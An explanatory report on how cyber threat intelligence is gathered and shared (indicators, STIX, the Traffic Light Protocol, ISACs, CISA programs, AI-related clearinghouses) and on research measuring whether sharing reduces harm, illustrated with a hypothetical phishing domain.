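# Public threat intelligence sharing and how it could isolate malicious actors and harmful AI systems

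## What is threat intelligence, and how does one attack help defend others?

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure, in a form that others can act on. Companies, government agencies and independent researchers gather it, mostly from attacks that have already hit someone, and share it as written reports, short warnings or data that security software can read directly. Someone who has built a fake login page or a piece of malicious software will usually try it on many targets, so the first target to notice can warn the others. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security with the phrase practitioners repeat, that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

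The smallest unit is the indicator, an observable sign of an attack: an internet address, a domain name, the subject line of a fraudulent email, or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). Tactics and techniques are an attacker's way of working, such as posing as the payroll department just before payday, and they change more slowly than indicators. Johnson and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for information that someone has analysed or enriched enough to support a decision. An address alone does not qualify, because the reader cannot tell whether it belongs to a criminal's server or to a hospital computer the criminal has broken into.

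Indicators are often shared through feeds, which are regularly updated streams that machines can read. Some feeds are free and some are paid. Feeds supply many blocklists, which are lists of addresses, domains, files or accounts that a system refuses to deal with, but a defender first decides how to handle each indicator. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine et al., 2023), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, explains that a defender may log any match, monitor it or block it outright, depending on the context that came with the indicator.

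### One phishing domain, from first report to block

In a hypothetical case, an attacker registers payroll-verify.example, copies the login page of a payroll service that hundreds of firms use, and emails the link to staff at a furniture maker. One employee types in a password, notices that nothing happens, and calls the security team.

An analyst there first has to confirm that the domain is malicious, since a worried employee could easily have found a clumsy but genuine page. She opens the link on a machine with no access to the company's network and finds that the form sends passwords to a server unconnected with the payroll service. She also sees that the domain is three days old. Then she searches the company's logs of domain lookups and finds two more employees who visited the page and told nobody. The server's internet address belongs to a cloud company that regularly reassigns addresses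 between customers, so she records the address as weak evidence and the domain as strong evidence.

Next she writes the domain down in a form that other people's software can read. The language for this is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). It grew out of a specification from the US Department of Homeland Security, and the members of a standards body, OASIS (2021), approved version 2.1 in June 2021. The part that does the detecting is one line:

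`[domain-name:value = 'payroll-verify.example']`

The brackets enclose one observation. The left side gives the kind of thing to look for and the property to compare, and the right side gives the value that counts as a match. One pattern can hold several tests. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 indicator*, a software vendor's documentation page, gives an example that matches either a full web address or its domain. The pattern is part of a larger record, the indicator object, which also includes its creator's name and any limits on sharing. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) provides separate objects for links, so that the analyst can tie the domain to a piece of malware, and for "sightings", so that a later recipient can record that they saw the same thing and how often.

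STIX standardises how indicators are written, but not how they are delivered. TAXII, a companion protocol that OASIS also maintains, lets client software at each subscribing organisation fetch indicators from a server. Other groups exchange indicators using MISP (Malware Information Sharing Platform), a tool with its own data format. People still share small batches in emails and blog posts, as Paine et al. note, since an indicator is only a short piece of text.

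The analyst also has to state how widely the indicator may be shared. For this she uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of five labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines them in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. TLP:RED restricts information to the participants in the exchange, TLP:AMBER+STRICT to their organisation, and TLP:AMBER to that organisation and its clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The two amber labels are easy to confuse, and Paine et al. swap their definitions. According to CISA, FIRST added TLP:AMBER+STRICT in August 2022 to make the labels easier to interpret and the limits on sharing clearer; many in the industry were already using the same caveat informally.

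She picks TLP:GREEN and sends the indicator to her industry's ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), a membership body through which companies in one industry share threat intelligence. A lamp manufacturer belongs to the same ISAC. Overnight, its software fetches the indicator and adds the domain to a blocklist on the company's DNS resolver, the service that turns domain names into addresses. In the morning, the attacker's email arrives there too and somebody clicks the link. The resolver refuses the lookup, so the page doesn't load, even though nobody at the lamp manufacturer has investigated anything. If a filtering service that handles lookups for many organisations had also received the indicator, it would have protected firms that had never heard of the ISAC.

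When the attacker lets the domain lapse months later, defenders should remove it from the blocklist, a step that is easy to forget. The entry no longer protects anyone, and it could cut off a harmless new owner. Paine et al. treat removal as a normal stage in an indicator's life and suggest that software gradually lower its confidence in an entry as it ages.

### Public sharing and closed groups

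The analyst could not post the domain on a public website because it was marked TLP:GREEN, though TLP:CLEAR would have allowed it. Under the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024), recipients may share TLP:GREEN information with peers and partner organisations but not on publicly accessible channels, and they need the source's explicit permission to share it more widely.

Public sharing reaches small firms that belong to no sharing group, but it also reaches attackers. An attacker who finds payroll-verify.example on a public list can switch to another domain. Johnson and colleagues call this kind of reaction "threat shifting", and add that careless disclosure can disrupt an investigation or an operation against a botnet, a network of compromised machines controlled without their owners' consent. Closed groups lower that risk and tend to get franker contributions. Paine et al.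 report from their experience as practitioners, without giving figures, that people censor themselves more in groups that are large, uneven in expertise or low in trust.

Individual researchers and national agencies share indicators for free, sometimes only with a small group, while security companies and some ISACs charge for theirs.

### Why an address is cheap to replace and a working method is not

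The lamp manufacturer's block stopped the attacker from using one domain there, but a new domain takes only a small fee and perhaps a day or two to start working everywhere. David Bianco, a security analyst, noticed this weakness in shared indicators early in 2013. That February, the security company Mandiant had published a report on a hacking group that it identified as a unit of the Chinese army. Defenders talked a great deal about the report's long list of domain names, but Bianco saw much less discussion of an appendix on the traces that more than 40 of the group's tools leave on computers and networks. In a blog post, *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), he ranked the types of indicator by how much trouble losing each one causes an attacker.

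File hashes are at the bottom. Changing a single bit of a file gives it a new hash, so an attacker can evade a block on the hash by adding one meaningless character. Internet addresses come next, and an attacker who works through an anonymising service may change address without noticing. A domain is slightly harder to replace, because somebody has to register it, pay for it and host it. Bianco placed the traces an attack leaves behind above domains. One example is a misspelt identifying line that the attacker's software sends with every web request. If a defender blocks requests containing that line, the attacker has to work out what gave the software away. Losing a whole tool is worse for the attacker, who must then find or write another and learn to use it.

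Tactics and techniques are at the top. In his slides for the talk *The Pyramid of Pain*, Bianco (2014) described them as the expression of an attacker's training, and judged that retraining is probably the hardest thing a defender can force on anyone even once. The slides also describe an incident response team that kept encountering the same tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change the tool's network protocol because it was an add-on. The team eventually realised that the signal keeping the connection open came from a deeper part of the program that never changed, and they then used it to detect the tool reliably.

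In the payroll case, blocking payroll-verify.example stops one domain. If the lamp manufacturer instead held back every outside email that links to a login page on a domain less than a week old, it would also catch the attacker's next fifty domains and force the attacker to change approach. But it would hold back some genuine mail too. Paine et al. describe this as the general trade-off. They note that a hash produces practically no false positives (harmless things that a system wrongly flags or blocks), whereas an identifying line in a web request may also come from legitimate software built on the same code library.

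Bianco's ranking is a practitioner's judgement, published without measurements. Ten years later, Paine et al. still called for research into how an attacker's pain, an indicator's lifespan and its precision are related. They also point to changes that make the ranking's levels less distinct. Cloud hosting and virtual private networks make it much easier for attackers to change addresses, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing framework that criminals also use, lets its users alter the network traces that Bianco placed in the middle.

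The lower levels are still useful. Attackers who could change an indicator often don't bother, so a defender who fails to block it misses an easy chance to stop them. Paine et al. report that lists of Cobalt Strike servers have disrupted real operations against public sector organisations, though the lists need constant updating. They consider indicators effective even against APT33, a group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. At the upper levels, a research centre at MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, took up Bianco's idea in 2023 and developed it into a method for building detections that are harder to evade. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes this method.

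### A shared vocabulary for methods

Two defenders can quickly check whether they have seen the same domain name, because it is an exact string. Attack methods are harder to compare, because two analysts may describe the same method so differently that neither recognises it in the other's report. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue gives them shared names to use. It began in 2013 as part of a MITRE research project on detecting intruders already inside a network, and MITRE (2026) now presents it as a common language for defenders. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action, a technique as the "how", and a procedure as the specific way a particular attacker carried out the technique. In the payroll case, the tactic is Initial Access, which MITRE describes as trying to get into the victim's network. The technique is phishing, and the procedure is a copied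 payroll page on a three-day-old domain.

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version, from 13 October 2026, contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks and cloud systems, along with entries on 178 groups. The release added techniques that target or use AI, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

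ATT&CK draws mostly on published threat reports, so it depends on others sharing their findings publicly first. MITRE updates it twice a year, which makes it a reference work that is much too slow to serve as a warning. MITRE also acknowledges that its staff cannot get to every report, so a group's absence from ATT&CK proves very little.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" for three different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes them in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is an ongoing and usually voluntary exchange, in several directions, to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is a one-way, formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria,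 and a law or an order usually requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it while it unfolds.

The furniture maker shared threat intelligence when its analyst wrote to the ISAC. If the stolen passwords exposed staff records, the firm may also have to report the breach to a regulator. Resetting those passwords is incident response. A firm can do any one of these well and neglect the others, so a breach that has been reported to a regulator may still not be contained.

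The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules under which contributing to a sharing group triggers a duty to report, because members would then contribute less. It would leave near-misses and weak early signals to voluntary channels. A broad reporting law would bind the Forum's own members, so they have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow. The worry that companies would share less is still reasonable, and it applies to a furniture maker as much as to an AI developer.

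### What it means to isolate an actor

Isolating an actor means cutting it off from the accounts, servers, addresses, money or victims it needs. Bianco wrote of "denying" an attacker the use of an indicator, which is the same idea on a smaller scale. Isolation does not require knowing the attacker's name, and it stops short of arrest.

It can also be partial, because different organisations control each of these things. The lamp manufacturer's block stopped the attacker from targeting one company's staff but left everything else in place. The company that registered payroll-verify.example could suspend the name, making it useless everywhere. The cloud company could shut down the server, the email provider could close the sending account, and a bank could freeze the account meant to receive diverted wages. Each would first need evidence it trusted, and the attacker could start again with whatever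 was left.

An AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, has some of the same needs. It runs on somebody's computers, usually under somebody's account, and connects to other systems from an address visible to them. It may have no bank account to freeze, but its operator (the person or organisation that runs it and is answerable for it) may not know it is doing harm and might switch it off after a single credible warning.

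## Who gathers it, and how does it travel between companies and governments?

The payroll case began when an employee noticed that a login page did nothing and called the security team. Defenders can't count on such reports, so they get much of their threat intelligence from systems built to collect it, each of which misses something.

### How collectors find attackers

Security companies rely mostly on telemetry, the records that their products send back from customers' machines, such as which programs ran, which domains they looked up and which files the product stopped. These records come from real attacks on organisations, but a vendor learns little about organisations that don't buy its products, or about devices such as home routers, which usually can't run them. Non-profits collect telemetry too. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal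 funding* (2026), the Multi-State ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, draws on roughly 400,000 endpoint security devices, thousands of users of a filtering DNS service and nearly 1,100 intrusion-detection sensors.

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake server with a weak password. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to it, so almost every connection is an attack or a scan, and the collector is spared most of the work of separating bad traffic from good. Honeypots are best at catching automated attacks that try every address they can find. They rarely catch an attacker who chose a particular victim, and a decoy server would have missed the payroll email entirely, because it has no staff to fool. (Some collectors run decoy mailboxes for that purpose.)

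In internet scanning, the collector contacts other people's machines instead of waiting to be contacted. ZMap, a tool that University of Michigan researchers released in 2013, could try one type of connection on every address in IPv4, the older internet numbering system, in under 45 minutes. Attackers' control servers often give recognisable responses, which researchers use to help compile lists of Cobalt Strike servers. However, a scan can't reach machines behind a firewall, and IPv6, the newer system, has far too many addresses to try one by one.

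Infected machines often contact a domain for instructions. A defender who gains control of that domain can point it at their own server, known as a sinkhole, which records the address of each infected machine that connects. In May 2017 Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, found an unregistered domain inside the WannaCry ransomware and registered it for about $10, intending to track infections. Unexpectedly, the malware stopped spreading when the domain responded. Most sinkholes only produce a rough list of victims. An office with 200 infected machines behind one address may count once, while a laptop that keeps changing address counts several times. The list also reveals little about who ran the botnet.

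Victims can describe what an attacker did after getting in and what damage it caused, details that sensors outside their networks seldom record. But they have to notice the attack first, and then be willing to talk about it.

Police can obtain attackers' own records by seizing their servers. When Dutch police seized Emotet botnet servers in January 2021, they found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, and set up a web page where people could check whether theirs were in it. Defenders' own sensors could not have produced that database. But an investigation can take years, and the police can't share much in the meantime without alerting the suspects.

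### Non-profits, MISP communities and vendors

Some of the most useful collectors share their results for free. The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet daily and runs honeypots and sinkholes, then sends reports to network owners who sign up, listing the infected or exposed machines on their networks. National response teams get reports for their whole country. Shadowserver checks who is asking before sending reports, because a list of vulnerable machines would also help an attacker.

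Spamhaus publishes blocklists that mail servers check before they accept a message. Abuse.ch, a project started by the Swiss researcher Roman Hüssy, runs public databases where volunteers submit malware samples and report malicious web addresses and control servers. Anyone, including the attackers whose servers are listed, can look up a submission within minutes. Because strangers can contribute, users have to trust the project's checks on what they submit.

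MISP, which began in the Belgian military in 2011, is software that any group can install on its own server and link to other groups' servers. Whoever enters an indicator chooses who can receive it: their own organisation, their community, directly connected communities, or everyone. An indicator shared with directly connected communities goes no further, because the receiving server lowers its sharing level when it arrives. Trust is local, since a bank may know the forty organisations on its own server but nothing about those two servers away.

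Commercial vendors often have the widest view of threats, and their customers usually get the details first. Vendors also publish some findings for free, partly as advertising, such as Mandiant's 2013 report on the Chinese army unit, which prompted Bianco's pyramid.

### ISACs, and what happened when one lost its funding

US banks formed one of the first ISACs in 1999, after a presidential directive asked each critical industry to organise its own sharing. Members usually pay fees in return for feeds, alerts and calls with people who run similar systems. Unlike a public database, an ISAC can vet applicants.

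The telecoms industry has just formed a new ISAC. T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026), a press release of 19 May, lists AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo as the founders, and their chief information security officers as the first board. The industry already had an ISAC, dating from 1984, that includes both companies and government agencies. The founders present the C2 ISAC as building on that body and say they need faster, more usable information. Eight security chiefs can probably speak more freely among themselves than in a larger forum with officials present, which may be part of the appeal. The founders expected the C2 ISAC to start work in June, so its ability to share information faster was untested when they announced it.

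The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended its funding for the Multi-State ISAC on 30 September 2025. DHS had designated the ISAC in 2010 as the main source of threat intelligence and monitoring for state and local governments, as Senate Democrats (2026) noted in a letter from their leader, Charles Schumer. Federal money had made membership free for more than 20 years. After the funding ended, the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the ISAC, began charging fees.

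Its membership fell by about 70 percent, from 18,574 that day to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies left with it. Kentucky reviewed its membership and decided it wasn't worth the price. John Gilligan, the Center's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that keeping almost half the states was a "huge success" given the short notice.

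Gilligan also said that the quality of the ISAC's intelligence hasn't suffered. As chief executive, he has an interest in saying so, but the telemetry gives his claim some support, since all three data sources have shrunk only slightly. Presumably many of the departing members had few sensors to begin with, in which case the towns that left have lost more than the ISAC has.

It is less clear how much they have lost. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes a free tier, MS-ISAC Connect, through which any organisation can attend events and access any data the centre generates, and a free first year for governments with annual budgets under $25 million. Some months later, however, Cybersecurity Dive reported that organisations that leave lose access to the threat data. A town that drops out may also pay more for cyber insurance, because insurers ask about ISAC membership.

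Some federal money may return. On 16 June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency clarified that local governments could spend federal cybersecurity grants on the Center for Internet Security's services, as long as they bought them individually, according to the Center's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*. The grants can also pay for MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to give the MS-ISAC $50 million a year, as MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program* reported in June.

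### CISA's automated exchange

CISA has run its own exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. Participants connect their software to it for free, send in indicators, and receive everyone else's in machine-readable form. CISA distributes the indicators through three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for organisations that have signed a further agreement. Membership is far broader than an ISAC's, and the exchange is fast because nobody has to read and forward each indicator.

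CISA's automated sharing program depends on very few contributors. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general, counted about 12 million shared indicators and defensive measures in 2020 but 810,000 in 2022, after a federal participant that had supplied some 9 million stopped contributing. The total rose above 10 million again in 2024, mainly because one private security platform joined that March. That platform supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal one.

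The number of AIS participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year per participant. That overstates the cost per organisation protected, since some participants are ISACs that can pass indicators on to their members. Participants who spoke to the auditors said they found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached gave feedback, so this is weak evidence.

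CISA's partial explanation is that it prioritised speed in the early days of AIS, and that commercial products have since met most organisations' basic needs, so defenders now want context and precision more than volume. CISA said it would start modernising its sharing in 2024, around a new platform. GovCon Wire reported that the agency later planned a contract worth $50 million to $100 million for the platform. CISA told the auditors that it had no near-term plan to close AIS, even if the 2015 Act behind it expired.

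### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

AIS moves data between machines. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), created in 2021, brings together people from companies, US agencies and foreign governments to plan for attacks, analyse those under way and write joint guidance. CISA describes it as voluntary and keeps policy debates out of it. The JCDC handles fewer cases than an automated exchange, but participants can ask each other what an indicator means.

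In January 2025 the JCDC published a playbook for AI, after two exercises with government and industry in 2024. The playbook describes what a company might tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and what CISA would do with the information. It doesn't require companies to share anything, and it treats AI mainly as something for attackers to target or exploit.

The JCDC may no longer have the staff to follow its playbook. It had few federal employees and relied on contractors to arrange meetings, write memos and maintain relations with more than 100 agencies. In July 2025 a contract lapsed, and the number of support staff from that contractor fell from over 100 to 10, according to people who spoke anonymously to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations but declined to identify them. Its budget request for 2027 would also cut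 the division that handles outside partnerships to 62 positions, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026).

CISA has also set up new advisory councils for government and industry under the name ANCHOR-CI, which *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) described in July. The councils can discuss threats and recommend policy, but that is different from responding to an attack as it happens.

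### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a more direct service called Share and Defend. The NCSC learns of many malicious sites, partly because members of the public forward suspicious emails to it. It passes the domains to internet providers and similar companies, which block them for their customers. Customers don't have to join anything, own a security product or know that the service exists. If the NCSC had received payroll-verify.example, it could have protected households and small firms that no ISAC would reach, but a domain listed by mistake would be blocked for them just as easily.

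The EU relies on a network of national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). A 2016 directive created the network, and its 2022 successor, NIS2, kept it. Each member state appoints at least one team. The EU institutions' own team also takes part, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat. If a Portuguese hospital finds that its stolen files are going to a server in the Netherlands, the Portuguese team can ask its Dutch counterpart for help, and the Dutch team will know which hosting company to call and what Dutch law allows. This takes longer than a feed, but it reaches someone who can get the server switched off, while a feed only helps its subscribers avoid it.

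### A government ISAC for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by DHS, to share intelligence about AI security threats across all critical industries. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI developers could use it to compare findings and brief the government, which could then warn everyone else.

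The latest official statement seems to date from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the plan was a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Andersen gave no launch date and said the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC, so "the AI-ISAC" may not refer to this plan.

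The technology industry's existing ISAC thinks the new one is unnecessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that other methods, such as phishing, have no ISAC of their own. It adds that the government can already send any intelligence about AI threats to the existing ISACs. IT-ISAC would lose ground to a new body, but its argument is a good one in the case of criminals who use AI to write better phishing emails, because the furniture maker's analyst would handle such an email the same way as before.

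It is less convincing when the AI system is itself under investigation. The best evidence is probably in the developer's logs, and a bank or a water company can't interpret an agent's behaviour without the developer's help. Some developers already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but most infrastructure companies aren't members. Connecting the two groups would be a reason for an AI-ISAC, although an existing ISAC could perhaps do it if the developers joined.

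### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that the White House launched on 14 July 2026, handles software flaws and does not keep lists of attackers. An executive order of 2 June had called for the clearinghouse because AI models were finding vulnerabilities faster than people could sort and fix them. According to the National Law Review, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and participation is voluntary.

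Suppose three companies use similar AI models to examine the same open-source library, and all find the same flaw in the same week. Without coordination, a volunteer maintainer gets three long reports and must work out that they describe one problem. Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and merges duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, an existing platform where coordinators privately contact the software's makers and agree on when to publish, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA has since scheduled a successor, VINCE-NT, which is where all reports meant for CISA should go after 17 November 2026, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

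A patch that comes out of this process stops every attacker who would have used the flaw, but it doesn't identify any of them. Gold Eagle would not have helped with payroll-verify.example, because the attacker didn't need a software flaw. A legal alert on Mondaq stresses that active incidents still go through the existing reporting channels, so a company under attack should use those rather than Gold Eagle.

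Opinions differ on how useful the clearinghouse will be, even for flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that filtering reports before they reach maintainers would be valuable. But Moussouris doubted that the clearinghouse could coordinate scanning, since "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent", and warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for hackers. Alex Stamos, of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather restore CISA's staff. Both spoke a month after the launch, when few details were public.

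The White House's AI task force discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which was summarising Reuters. The government has left CISA out of its public discussions of the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

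## Does sharing measurably reduce harm?

The attacks that sharing prevents are harder to count than the indicators shared. A firm that blocks a phishing domain rarely learns whether any of its staff would have entered a password there. Most researchers have therefore measured what is easier to observe, such as how many threats a feed lists or how quickly it lists them, and left the effect on harm to be inferred.

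The number of indicators shared through CISA's automated exchange fell sharply between 2020 and 2022, which could have served as a natural experiment. If the indicators had been preventing many attacks, participants should have suffered more attacks in 2022. But the inspector general's auditors reported volumes, costs and a few opinions, which can't establish whether sharing reduced harm.

### What a late warning can still prevent

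Suppose payroll-verify.example stays online for 20 hours, victims arrive at an even rate, and the furniture maker's warning reaches other firms at hour 12. By then, 60 percent of the victims have handed over their passwords. Even if every other firm blocks the domain immediately, the warning can protect at most the remaining 40 percent. A warning at hour 6 could protect up to 70 percent.

Gaps in a feed and in its readership lower the limit further. Across many malicious sites, the share of victims that a feed can spare is roughly

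`share spared ≤ c × r × (1 − d / L)`

where c is the share of sites that the feed lists, r is the share of potential victims whose employer or software blocks what it lists, d is the delay before the block takes effect, and L is how long a site stays up. With the same 12-hour delay and 20-hour life, a feed that lists half of all sites and protects half of the potential victims spares at most 10 percent. (This treats the sites a feed misses as no more or less dangerous than the ones it lists.)

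Victims don't arrive evenly over time. People tend to open an email within hours of receiving it, so a mass mailing probably claims most of its victims early, and a warning at hour 12 would then spare fewer than 40 percent of them. A fake shop that people find through a search engine may collect victims slowly at first, in which case a late block would spare a larger share.

Researchers have measured c and d many times, but they know much less about r and even less about what happens to the people a block protects.

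### Phishing sites that the removal company didn't know about

Some of the best and oldest evidence that sharing would reduce harm comes from research on phishing. Banks hire companies to take fake copies of their websites offline, and in 2008 these companies generally didn't share their lists of fake sites with each other. In *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) analysed six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two of the removal companies, so they could see when a site was known to somebody but not to the company hired to remove it.

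Each of the two companies worked for about 50 to 100 banks, and more than a third of the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the company responsible, Moore told Harvard Magazine. A site lasted about five days longer if the company was unaware of it, and about two days longer if the company learned of it some time after somebody else had, according to CircleID (2008), which covered the paper's presentation. The finding helped explain a discrepancy that Clayton described in a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. The two researchers kept measuring average lifetimes of a few days, while removal companies reckoned that they got sites taken down within hours, probably because they were thinking only of the sites they knew about.

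Moore and Clayton then estimated the money lost over the extra days, using what they called a "rough and ready" model of how many visitors a site deceives. Shostack, in *The Costs of Secrecy*, quoted their estimate of an extra $326 million, and Virus Bulletin (2008) reported it as an annual loss.

The site lifetimes are more reliable than the dollar estimates. A site that stays up longer can deceive more people, but one that a specialist company never noticed may have attracted few visitors, so its extra days may have done less damage than the model implies. The comparison also assumes that a company would take down a site on a rival's list as quickly as one it had found itself. That seems reasonable, since Moore said the companies could typically remove a page within 24 hours of learning about it.

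Browsers now warn people away from many phishing sites that are still online, so an extra day before takedown probably does less harm than it did in 2008. The study has an advantage over most later work because it tracked the malicious sites themselves and measured how much longer they survived when information about them was not shared.

### How much the feeds miss

Later researchers have mostly studied the lists. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018, checking each one hourly. The feeds included public lists, paid services and a members-only exchange run by Facebook. They defined a feed's coverage as the share of the threats it should contain that it does contain, and its accuracy as the share of its entries that belong there. Calculating either one exactly would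 require a complete list of the threats, which nobody has.

Internet scanning is nearly an exception. Attackers' machines try huge numbers of addresses to find vulnerable ones, and some attempts reach a "network telescope" at the University of California, San Diego, which monitors more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Li and colleagues counted a machine as a scanner if it tried 25 of these addresses in the same way within five minutes. They found about 20.7 million scanning addresses in the first three months of 2018, and the scanning feeds together listed 1.7 percent of them. Even among machines that tried more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10 percent.

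Finding only 1.7 percent is a poor result, but scanning is a fairly mild threat, and a feed's maintainers may not want to list every infected home router that scans for ten minutes and stops. The addresses the feeds did list were mostly correct, since 85 percent of them appeared in the telescope's data. The 1.7 percent also doesn't apply to phishing domains or botnet control servers, which a telescope can't count.

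For other kinds of threat, Li and colleagues could only compare the feeds with each other. In the feeds covering botnets, malware servers, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws, more than 97 percent of addresses appeared in just one feed. The figure was 88 percent for machines that guess passwords and 73 percent for scanners. Data from 2016 showed a similar pattern. The largest feeds did not contain everything in the smaller ones, so a defender can't get full coverage by subscribing only to the largest. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox, so blocking every listed address automatically would also block legitimate traffic.

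Low overlap between feeds could mean that each records attacks the others miss, so pooling them adds protection. This is a good argument for sharing. It could also mean that each feed records such a small fraction of attacks that the pool may still miss most of them, as it did with scanning. Li and colleagues think both are partly true because the number of malicious addresses is huge, collection methods differ, and attackers don't strike everywhere equally.

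### Do expensive feeds do better?

The paid services in that study were fairly cheap and mostly curated or combined other people's data. Leading vendors do their own investigations and charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences forbid customers to share the data with researchers. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues therefore placed one of their team as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of these vendors. The intern analysed the data on the premises and gave the others only totals.

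Both vendors claimed to track 22 of the same hacking groups. For those groups, the share of indicators that appeared in both vendors' data between 2013 and 2018 averaged 2.8 percent for internet addresses, 4.0 percent for domains and 2.5 percent for file hashes. The team used generous matching rules, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days. Vendors give the same group different names, so some of the mismatch could come from pairing the wrong groups, but only a great many such errors could hide a large overlap.

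A separate comparison over five months of 2018 allows a rough guess at how much each vendor covered. The second vendor listed 13 percent of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3 percent of the second's. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and seeing what share of the next catch has tags. By the same reasoning, if the two vendors had found indicators independently and at random, the second would have covered about 13 percent of all the indicators that could be found, and the first about 1.3 percent. That assumption is doubtful because the vendors have different customers and so see different victims, which would make these estimates too low. The calculation also depends on only 44 shared indicators. Still, it suggests that a high price does not guarantee a near-complete list.

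The paid data barely overlapped with the free data. Fewer than 1 percent of either vendor's indicators appeared in any of four widely used open feeds. However, the comparison couldn't show whether the paid data stopped any attacks.

### How late the warnings are

The scanning feeds were late as well as incomplete. Li and colleagues found that a typical address appeared in most of them one to three days after the telescope first recorded it, and in the slowest after almost nine days. The gap between the two expensive vendors averaged over a month, but Bouwman and colleagues had only 44 cases to compare. One vendor was first in 16 of them and the other in 28.

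The results are better for web addresses. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about 6 million distinct records from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023. The records were in STIX, the format the furniture maker's analyst used. The researchers compared the records' dates with those on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses against dozens of security scanners. The sources shared about 72 percent of the malicious web addresses before VirusTotal received them or on the same day.

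This is encouraging, but a same-day warning could come 1 hour after a site goes live or 19 hours after. VirusTotal's date is also only when somebody first submitted the address, which may be well after the first victim.

File hashes took much longer to be listed. Only two of the ten sources ever listed the early samples of the Mirai botnet and WannaCry ransomware. They listed the Mirai sample 43 and 55 days after it first appeared on VirusTotal, and the WannaCry sample 96 and 109 days after. Later variants took between 10 and 50 days on average. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54 percent of malware samples were active for only 24 hours. For those samples, d is far larger than L, so sharing the hash protects nobody, though it may still help an investigator work out what happened.

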